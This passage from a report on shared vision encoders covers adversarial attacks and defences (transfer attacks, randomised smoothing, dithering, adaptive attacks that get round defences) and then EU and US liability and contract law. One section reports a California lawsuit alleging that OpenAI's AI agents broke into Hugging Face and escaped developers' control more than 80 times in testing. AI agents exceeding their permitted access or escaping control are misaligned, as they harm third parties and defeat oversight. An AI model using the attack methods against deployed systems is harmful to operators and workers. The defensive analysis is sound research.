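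Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found a similar pattern in encoders without adversarial training. With a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder, the best self-supervised encoder kept 40.3% accuracy under a range of attacks, while one trained on labelled images kept 31.2%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably. In object detection and segmentation, all the encoders were about equally vulnerable, perhaps because the larger components on top had their own weaknesses. A provider's robustness score for classification may therefore be of little use to a maker building a defect segmenter.

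A maker could instead start from an ordinary encoder and do all the adversarial training during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this can badly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, sometimes enough to make the model useless. Gradually raising the perturbation budget during training helps. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that adversarial training of the whole LLaVA system failed with an ordinary CLIP encoder but worked with ΔCLIP. With ΔCLIP, the training raised the score on picture questions from 41.1% to 52.4% under attack at 8/255. A product maker who wants to train for robustness therefore depends on somebody having published a robust encoder.

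### Does publishing a robust encoder help attackers?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) reported a drawback of adversarial training in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 image classifiers adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. They then built attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones. The table shows average accuracy after the attacks, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

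| Attack built on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues explain this by the parts of an image each model relies on. In a photograph of an ostrich, their robust model relied on the head, body and legs, whereas the ordinary one relied on patches of feather and background. To fool the robust model, an attacker has to disturb the head, body and legs, which other models also use. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on commercial models work partly by adding a faint picture of the target.

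This test used an attack budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. In the same paper, a direct attack at 5/255 left most of the robust models with less than 13% accuracy. The test therefore shows how attacks transfer when the budget is far larger than in training, and the pattern might be weaker at 2/255.

If the pattern holds, publishing a robust encoder gives attackers a better substitute model. Makers of ordinary closed products lose a little, since accuracy fell from 32.9% to 26.6%. Makers of robust closed products lose much more, because part of their apparent protection came from attackers using ordinary substitutes. But attackers can already download robust CLIP encoders or train one on two GPUs, so a provider that keeps its encoder private does little to hinder them and mostly deprives product makers who can't afford adversarial training, such as the foundry-camera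 maker. Publishing looks better, provided that makers also test their products with attacks built on robust models. Awad and colleagues recommend that providers measure how well attacks built on their model transfer, as well as how well the model resists attacks.

### Guarantees and their limits

All these scores measure robustness against attacks that researchers have tried, and a better attack could lower them. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) calls this empirical robustness and contrasts it with certified robustness, where a proof shows that no attack within stated limits can succeed.

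Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for a large model. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, pB that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then no change to the picture shorter than R can alter the result, where

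R = (σ/2)[z(pA) − z(pB)]

and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee holds because a small change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't shift far.

With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z(pA) is 1.28 and z(pB) is −1.28, so the radius R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. A change of 8/255 to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has length 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 38 times the radius. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.2/255. Extending the guarantee to 12.2 with the same pA and pB would require noise with σ = 9.5, nearly ten times the range from black to white.

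The guarantee applies to wrong answers too. If the camera's smoothed model already passes a cracked casting, the guarantee means only that a small change to the image won't make the model reject the part.

The original 2019 method gave certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by putting a diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier doesn't have to be retrained to tolerate noise, so a product maker can use the method with a model that it can't change. However, the formula is still the same, and a full 8/255 change remains far outside the radius. Certification is also slow, since the 2019 work classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which is hardly practical for a camera on a moving production line.

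### Cleaning the picture first

A maker who gives up the proof can run a denoiser once per picture. Other processing, such as compression or blurring, takes less compute and may also destroy an attacker's pixel changes. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods in front of a small frozen DINOv2 encoder, with attacks limited to 3/255. The SIA attack computes its gradients on randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of the picture, so its changes are more likely to survive processing. The figures are classification accuracy in per cent.

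| Processing | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |

Dithering, an old printing technique, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, in this case three, and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels that haven't been processed yet. This removes fine differences but keeps the average colour of each small area about right.

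JPEG compression looks like a useful defence against PGD but gives almost no protection against SIA. Dithering with blur worked much better, but it lowered accuracy without an attack by four points, and by more on other tasks. When Belousov and colleagues used this defence with PaliGemma, accuracy on questions with numerical answers fell from 72.7% to 56.8% without any attack, which would matter to a product that counts parts in a tray.

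For inspection, the obvious danger is that the processing removes the defect. *Beyond Classification* (2025) shows an example in which a diffusion denoiser removed a boat from a photograph, so the segmentation came out empty. A hairline crack is far smaller and may be easier to remove. A larger encoder may need less drastic processing. With the largest DINOv2 model that Belousov and colleagues tested, and dithering without blur as the defence, a search for matching buildings was 88.9% accurate under SIA, almost as accurate as with no attack and no defence.

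A maker can also train the cleaning step. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes a robust auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each picture before the foundation model receives it. A maker can train the auto-encoder without access to the foundation model, so this defence would suit customers of a closed service.

Detection tries to recognise altered pictures without changing them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists it alongside denoising as one of the main families of defence. Attacks in a factory are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one picture in 10,000 is altered. In a million pictures, it flags 95 of the 100 altered ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer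 than one alarm in 100 is real. Staff would soon stop investigating alarms unless the false ones were also useful, for example because many revealed a dirty lens.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can appear to work because it blocks the attack used to test it. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel's brightness, a change too small to alter the rounded value doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model may still misclassify a slightly altered version of the picture. An attacker who knows about the rounding can search for one by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient and applying it only when checking the result.

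Chen and Liu write that attacks designed for particular defences later weakened many that had seemed successful, and that researchers should test every defence against the best attack of this kind. A stronger standard test can also be enough to expose a weak defence. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, compared several robust CLIP encoders at a budget of 1/255. One of them, TGA-ZSR, had 37.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Their own encoder had 39.2% under PGD and 37.7% under AutoAttack. A product maker who tested only with PGD would have considered the two encoders nearly equal in robustness.

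Xing and colleagues' encoder also shows why a robustness score should be reported with its perturbation budget. They trained the encoder with a budget of 1/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 37.7% at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

Belousov and colleagues tested dithering against an informed attacker, and accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%. A better-designed attack would probably lower accuracy further, because theirs, as they describe it, imitated the rounding but left out the blur. The blur has an ordinary gradient, so it is easy to include. In one setting their attack was so weak that even the undefended encoder kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the normal version of the attack. Khan and Krawczyk gave their inspection defence a harder test, in which the attack used gradients through both of the defence's stages.

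A product maker with six engineers may not be able to design such an attack, but it can at least ask the supplier of a defence who tried to break it, with what budget, and whether the testers knew how the defence worked.

### Measures that don't rely on the model

An operator can limit the damage from a wrong answer without knowing what caused it.

| Measure | What it stops or limits | What gets past it |
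|---|---|---|
| Limits on a robot's speed and force | Injury and breakage from any wrong movement | Slow mistakes, such as packing the wrong part |
| An independent sensor | Wrong distances or positions from the camera's model | Errors about anything the sensor doesn't measure |
| Inspection by a different physical method | Defects that cameras miss, with or without an attacker | Defects that only a camera can find |
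| Human confirmation | Wrong actions that a person can recognise from the evidence | Errors in cases that nobody sends to a person |
| A safe fallback | Outages, withdrawn models and faults that the system has noticed | Wrong answers that look normal |

Speed limits work well because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. An arm at 0.25 metres per second carries a sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 metre per second and stops in a much shorter distance. A separate safety controller has to enforce the limit, because if it is set only in the software that carries out the model's commands, someone who gets into that computer can remove it. Even with a speed limit, a patch on the bench could make the robot fail most of its tasks.

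To be independent, a second sensor must use a different source of information, so choosing one from a different maker is not enough. In the toy example, an altered picture made the distance sensor report 2.0 metres for an object 0.5 metres away. A laser rangefinder measures how long light takes to return, so changing the pixels after the camera has taken the picture doesn't affect it. If the two readings disagree, the robot can act on the shorter one or stop. A second camera with the same encoder would also have reported 2.0 metres if it had received the same altered picture.

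For castings, the same reasoning favours adding an ultrasonic or X-ray test rather than another camera, as long as the results aren't interpreted by a model that shares the first camera's encoder. But the two methods back each other up only on defects that both can find. If only ultrasound finds deep cracks and only the camera finds surface stains, each of those defects still has a single check.

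Testing every part this way may be too slow, but testing random samples can reveal a problem that has already begun. Suppose a plant tests a random 5% of the castings that its camera passes, and the test never misses a crack. Once the camera has wrongly passed 60 cracked castings, there is a 95% chance that the plant has caught at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Most of the 60 will have moved down the line by then, so the plant needs records that let it recall them. Sampling works equally well whether the cause is an attack, a backdoor or a silent update that shifted the scores.

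A person can usually still see the crack in a picture altered by 8/255, so human errors have little in common with the encoder's. Human review helps only if the reviewer looks at the photograph. Someone who reads only a maintenance assistant's written summary before clicking "approve" is checking the model's answer against itself. Many plants would have staff review only rejected parts, because there are few of them, but this would miss an attack that gets cracked castings accepted. A person who has approved a thousand correct answers in a row may also not look closely at the next one.

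The safe fallback depends on the machine. An inspection line can hold its castings until the service returns, and an assistant's maker can switch to another provider. A robot arm can usually stop, though it should keep its grip on whatever it is carrying. Letting parts through unchecked while inspection is down is dangerous, because an attacker could then get bad castings accepted just by cutting the network connection. Even a safe fallback lets an attacker stop production if a few altered pictures can trigger it.

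### One defence at the source or many in the products

Making a shared model robust takes less total work than defending each product separately. One provider or research group can train a robust encoder once, whereas each product maker that fine-tunes adversarially may need ten times its usual training time and people who know how to test the result. In Ma and colleagues' sample, 90% of the models trace back to 161 root models, so robust versions of a fairly small number of models could in principle protect many products.

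A more robust encoder would reach products unevenly. Customers of a closed service would get it as soon as the provider installed it. They would get no notice of the update, however, and a maker with unusual images might suddenly find its product far less accurate. Makers using a downloaded encoder would have to install the new one and refit their products. Some would decide that the added robustness isn't worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and they could be right in the case of a camera inside a locked plant.

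Defending the shared model also leaves every product built on it with the same gaps. Work on robust CLIP encoders concentrated on the image encoder and left the text encoder unchanged. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that changing one character reduced CLIP's accuracy on news articles to 44.5%, and that a robust text encoder raised it to 63.3%. Until makers adopted such an encoder, every product that used CLIP to match pictures with text shared that weakness, however robust its image encoder was. ΔCLIP's 5% accuracy on satellite images under attack is another such gap, which a provider that tested only on ImageNet would have missed.

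If each product has its own defence, an attacker could in theory need a new attack for each one. But each attack could be easy, since few makers can afford adversarial training or proper testing. The defences may also be similar in practice. Small firms tend to pick a free, simple method, and if most of them picked JPEG compression, SIA would defeat nearly all of their defences.

Changes to the encoder can't weaken a speed limit or an ultrasonic test, so an operator has good reason to pay for such safeguards even when the provider's model is robust. However, each safeguard protects only one plant, and none helps with an assistant whose only output is text.

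## Who is legally responsible when a shared model fails

Suppose a robot arm packs parts at a factory in the European Union. The arm's maker built its vision model by fine-tuning an image encoder that another firm had trained. Somebody leaves an object on the bench, and an adversarial pattern on its surface causes the model to locate things incorrectly. The arm hits a worker and breaks her wrist.

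Whoever left the object is the obvious wrongdoer, but the police may never find that person. The worker can instead seek compensation from the encoder's provider, the arm's maker and the factory that employs her. Safety law gives each of these firms duties before any accident happens, and regulators can punish firms that neglect their duties. Liability law determines who compensates the worker afterwards.

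### What the encoder's provider owes the arm's maker

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and finished AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main duties of firms that provide general-purpose models are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform product makers who build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

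For the arm, the duty to inform product makers matters most. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the inputs it accepts, what a product needs to run it, and where the training data came from. This information should let product makers understand the model's limitations, so it should arguably include a known weakness to printed patterns. But the Commission's list does not include adversarial test results, so a provider could supply every listed item without mentioning that weakness.

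It is doubtful whether the arm's encoder counts as a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An encoder such as DINOv2 produces only embeddings, so it fails the second condition. It could still count, in exceptional cases, if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. DINOv2 supports classification, segmentation, depth estimation and inspection, but each of these needs another component on top. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

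Even the language model inside a robot policy may fall below the training-compute threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. The Llama 2 model inside OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold.

The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. A maintenance assistant may well run on such a model, but these duties concern risks to the EU as a whole, so a provider could fulfil them without checking whether a sticker can cause a robot arm to make a mistake.

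If the encoder did count as a general-purpose model, its provider could avoid the documentation duties by releasing it under a free and open-source licence, unless the model posed systemic risk. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a licence doesn't qualify as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires such permission above 700 million monthly users.

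### When fine-tuning makes a firm the model's provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning normally makes the arm's maker the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples, so a maker who retrains every weight on 1% as much data uses about 1% of the original compute. If the maker can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

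The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. A maker whose changes to an ordinary model do reach it has to document only those changes and the data it added.

The amount of compute used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety, though. A maker can weaken an encoder's resistance to altered images with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the rules for general-purpose models would not require it to document the change. The maker would still be responsible for the arm as a finished product.

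### Robustness duties and the exception for machines

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses such failures most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the system must have safeguards against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components such as compromised encoders, and inputs designed to make a model err, known as adversarial examples. Article 15 doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or what minimum score it must reach. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail.

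Under EU law, AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) clarified what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or automation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety is. A camera that sorts out scratched door handles is therefore not a safety component, while a vision model that steers a robot arm beside a worker probably is. A camera that checks brake castings is harder to classify, because a missed crack could later injure a driver.

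Article 25 divides responsibility along the supply chain. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a firm can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of a lower-risk system so that it becomes high-risk. A factory might make such a change of purpose by taking a program meant for counting boxes and using it to stop robots when people come near.

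The firm that first supplied the system must then help the new firm. Since the 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes telling it about known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component, such as a model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs. Regulators will be able to fine firms that breach this duty. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

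The provider of an open image encoder could therefore avoid both sets of duties if the encoder isn't a general-purpose model. The rules for general-purpose models wouldn't require the provider to give product makers documentation, and the open-source exemption from Article 25 would apply.

Neither Article 15 nor Article 25 applies directly to the robot arm any more. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products covered mainly by their own safety laws. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15 and the Act's other technical requirements, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission is not required to carry over Article 25.

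*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That is fair for the requirements on the arm itself, but not for the encoder supplier's duty to help the arm's maker, which has no equivalent on the list. If the same encoder went into a hospital scanner, Article 25 could still apply, because the Omnibus did not move medical devices.

Until 2028 the arm's maker has to work from general machinery law. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says its essential safety requirements apply in full even though no harmonised standards on AI are available yet. One requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The arm's maker therefore has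 to consider altered objects before 2028.

The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers that breach those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market from this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
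| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, and the latest date for machinery's own AI requirements |

The maker of a hospital scanner already on sale before August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage improvements, since replacing a fragile encoder with a robust one might count as a significant change.

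Official guidance may clarify such cases. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibility along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Compensation for the injured worker

To recover lost wages, which fines under safety law don't cover, the worker can use the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). As first published, it covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old 1985 directive covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". If the factory's arm was placed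 on the market in 2025, the old directive still applies.

Liability under the directive doesn't depend on carelessness. The worker must prove that the arm was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. An arm is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the arm's foreseeable use and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If the vision model's purpose was to stop the arm near people, the court must also consider its failure to do so.

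The law now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs inside the arm or on a distant server. The arm's maker is liable for the whole arm, including a defective encoder that it built in. The encoder's provider is also liable if a defect in the encoder made the arm defective. If both firms are liable and the worker's damages are €80,000, she can claim the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

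An encoder that steers a robot fits the directive's definition of a component well, since the definition covers any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer integrates into a product. The provider still has some room to dispute that its encoder is a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, exclude mere information and source code, and the provider might argue that a file of weights is closer to information than to a working program.

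Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. It covers the worker's injury and would cover her own phone if the arm crushed it, but not the factory's broken tools, spoiled castings or lost production. A camera that wrongly rejects a thousand sound parts may cost its operator a great deal without giving anyone a claim under the directive.

### How the worker can prove her case

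Unlike the firms, the worker doesn't know how the vision model works. The directive reduces this disadvantage in several ways. For example, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the arm's maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This evidence might include camera images from the moment of the accident and robustness test results.

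The court presumes that the arm was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the arm did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the evidence is still too technical for her to prove the case in the usual way, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, for example by showing that the arm would have hit her whatever the camera detected.

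A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, and the arm's maker has probably never seen the encoder's training data. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The worker therefore has a practical reason to sue the encoder's provider as well, even if the arm's maker has enough money to pay her.

### The defences

If a defect in the arm and the act of whoever left the object together caused the injury, the arm's maker is still liable for all of it. The European Union gives the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The worker's own fault, such as climbing over a safety barrier, can reduce her compensation. A warning in the manual to keep patterned objects away from the arm would not by itself make a defective arm safe.

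Both firms might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the firm itself knew. By 2025, researchers had published patches that mislead robot policies, so this defence looks weak for an arm sold in 2027. The defence also covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it doesn't protect firms from liability for a known weakness that nobody can fully repair, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples.

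The encoder's provider has two better arguments. One is that the maker's fine-tuning probably caused the defect, so it didn't exist when the provider supplied the encoder. An expert could check this by showing the object to the original encoder. If the object distorts the original's embeddings as badly as the fine-tuned version's, the arm probably inherited the weakness. The result would differ between arms. In Pang and colleagues' tests, patches designed on a public ancestor model badly disrupted OpenVLA but barely affected pi-0.5.

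The provider could also argue that the fault lies in the arm's design. It could point out that it trained the encoder to compare photographs, and that a competent robot maker would have added a separate controller to limit the arm's speed near people. This is probably its strongest defence, since the speed limit would have worked whatever the camera recorded.

Firms that keep control of a product's software stay liable for defects that appear later. If the arm sends its pictures to a provider's servers and an unannounced update causes the accident, the arm's maker can't escape liability by showing that the old version was safe. It chose to connect the arm to that service, which counts as control. The maker also can't blame the internet connection if the arm keeps moving blindly after losing contact. Internet access isn't part of the product, but a product that becomes unsafe without it may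 be defective.

The worker has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the arm went on the market. Ordinary software updates don't restart the ten-year period, so a worker injured by a twelve-year-old arm may have no claim under the directive, even if the maker updated its vision model last month.

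### Open-source encoders and national law

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the encoder this way, the worker couldn't claim against the university, but she could still hold the arm's maker liable for the encoder's defects. The foundry-camera maker that downloads a free encoder therefore takes on the legal risk of a component it can't fully inspect.

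A free release by a large company is harder to classify. Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity, for instance if users provide personal data in exchange, but uploading it to a public site does not make it one. Meta earns nothing directly from a download of DINOv2, but it is a business, and courts will have to decide whether such a release is part of its commercial activity. The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on the licence and on what the provider publishes, so a provider could be exempt under one law and not the other.

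The encoder's release date may also matter. An arm that goes on sale in 2027 may contain an encoder released in 2023. The arm clearly falls under the new directive, but the encoder's provider could argue that the encoder reached the market earlier and so falls under the old one, which didn't mention software. The new directive's transitional rule does not specifically address this case.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, the worker generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Countries may make its protection stricter or weaker only where it allows them to. They can, for example, remove the defence for undiscoverable defects in certain products. They also decide how the firms share the cost and what the worker receives for pain and suffering.

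National law also continues to govern negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### What the factory owes

The factory's duties come mainly from workplace safety law, which requires employers to assess risks and provide safe equipment. The factory would have to follow the maker's instructions for the arm, keep its guards in place and investigate near misses. In some countries, including Germany, an accident insurance scheme pays the injured worker and largely shields her employer from lawsuits. The scheme may then be able to take over her claim against the arm's maker.

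A factory can also legally become a manufacturer. Under the directive, a firm that develops a product for its own use counts as the manufacturer, and so can one that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service. Siemens, which fine-tuned pi-0.5 to pack accessory bags at its own plant, was in effect both product maker and operator. A plant that retrains a purchased arm on its own parts could be in a similar position. It could avoid liability by proving that its changes were unrelated to the defect, but this would be difficult if it had retrained the whole vision model.

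### How American courts have treated AI firms

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have decided few cases about AI models. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A provider that published an encoder without knowing about the arm would face only the first kind of claim. If its engineers had helped to tune the arm, it could face both.

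The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied these ideas to a language model. A mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. It also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The court decided only that such claims could succeed if she proved the facts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the model was defective.

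Courts have also considered whether vendors are liable for decisions their software makes for customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of employers who delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. Under this theory the vendor can be liable, and the employers remain responsible for their own hiring.

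The best-known decision against an operator is Canadian and does not bind American courts. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

An injured American worker usually can't sue her employer for negligence, because state workers' compensation schemes pay her regardless of fault and bar most such lawsuits in return. She would probably sue the arm's maker, and also the encoder's provider if she could show that the encoder was defective or that the provider had helped build the arm. None of these rulings concerned a robot or an altered image, so the outcome is hard to predict.

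### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The state also alleges that the break-in was foreseeable. It is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a community.

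According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties. A court might count violations differently, but the orders and repayment probably matter more to OpenAI.

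No court has ruled on these allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has investigated openly since the break-in. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

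The California case concerns OpenAI's own testing and involves no separate product maker, so a ruling would not settle who pays when a customer's robot injures someone. It could still matter to providers of shared models, because the state's theory doesn't require a defective product. If that theory succeeds, a provider might be liable for unsafe testing or misleading safety claims before anyone builds on its model.

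### Whether responsibility belongs upstream or downstream

Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should follow the actors best placed to manage the risk. With a shared encoder, different firms are best placed to manage different parts of that risk.

The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it has the training data, can test the model more thoroughly than its customers can, and may hear about failures in many products. It can also repair the encoder once for everyone. Suppose 200 firms use an encoder whose weakness costs each of them €20,000 a year in claims, or €4 million a year in total, and a robust version would cost €1 million to train. No single firm would spend €1 million to save €20,000 a year, but the provider would if it had to bear the €4 million.

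The example assumes that the repair works and that every maker installs it. Strict upstream liability could also lead providers to stop publishing encoders, including robust ones.

The argument for holding the product maker responsible is that the maker controls how the model is used. The same encoder might sort holiday photographs or steer a heavy robot arm, and its provider may not know which. Only the arm's maker can decide how fast the arm moves and whether a second sensor checks the distance.

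For the broken wrist, the argument for holding the arm's maker liable is stronger, because the maker could have prevented the injury without repairing the encoder and the worker can easily identify the maker. But if the maker always bears the whole cost, the provider has little reason to fix a weakness that affects 200 products. The EU's combination of full liability to the worker and a later claim between the firms is therefore sensible. How well it works depends on whether the maker can prove its case against the provider and on what their contract allows.

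### Where the law leaves gaps

Of everyone in the example, the arm's maker is in the weakest position to get information before the accident. It is legally responsible for the encoder but may have no legal right to know how the encoder behaves under attack. The 2028 machinery rules could require thorough robustness tests of the finished arm without requiring the encoder's provider to help with them. The maker would have to obtain that help by contract if the encoder is closed, and may have nobody to ask if it is free.

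The law also protects injured people much better than companies that lose production. If an altered image shuts down five factories without hurting anyone, the directive provides no compensation, and each factory has to rely on its contracts, insurance and national law. The same is true of an outage at a model provider.

Courts also consider products one at a time, even when many share a weakness. A court may find an arm defective without direct proof if it belongs to the same production series as an arm already proven defective. A different maker's arm with the same encoder isn't obviously part of that series, so the next injured worker may have to prove the weakness again. The arm's maker must make its own product safe, but neither the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems nor the directive requires it to find out how many other products would fail on the same object.

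## Who pays: contracts and insurance

The law may let the injured worker claim her full €80,000 from either the robot arm's maker or the provider of its model. The contract between the two firms then largely determines how they divide the cost. Contracts matter even more for losses that product liability law doesn't cover, such as lost output when a production line stops.

### What model providers promise

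Suppose the arm's maker pays €500 a month for a closed model and the arm sends its camera pictures to that model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here €6,000. If the maker pays the worker €80,000 and a court puts half the blame on the provider, the cap would cut the maker's €40,000 claim to €6,000, as far as the applicable law allows. The terms also rule out claims for lost production, lost profits and the cost of a substitute service, so a maker that has to compensate a factory for a day's lost output can't recover any of that money from the provider.

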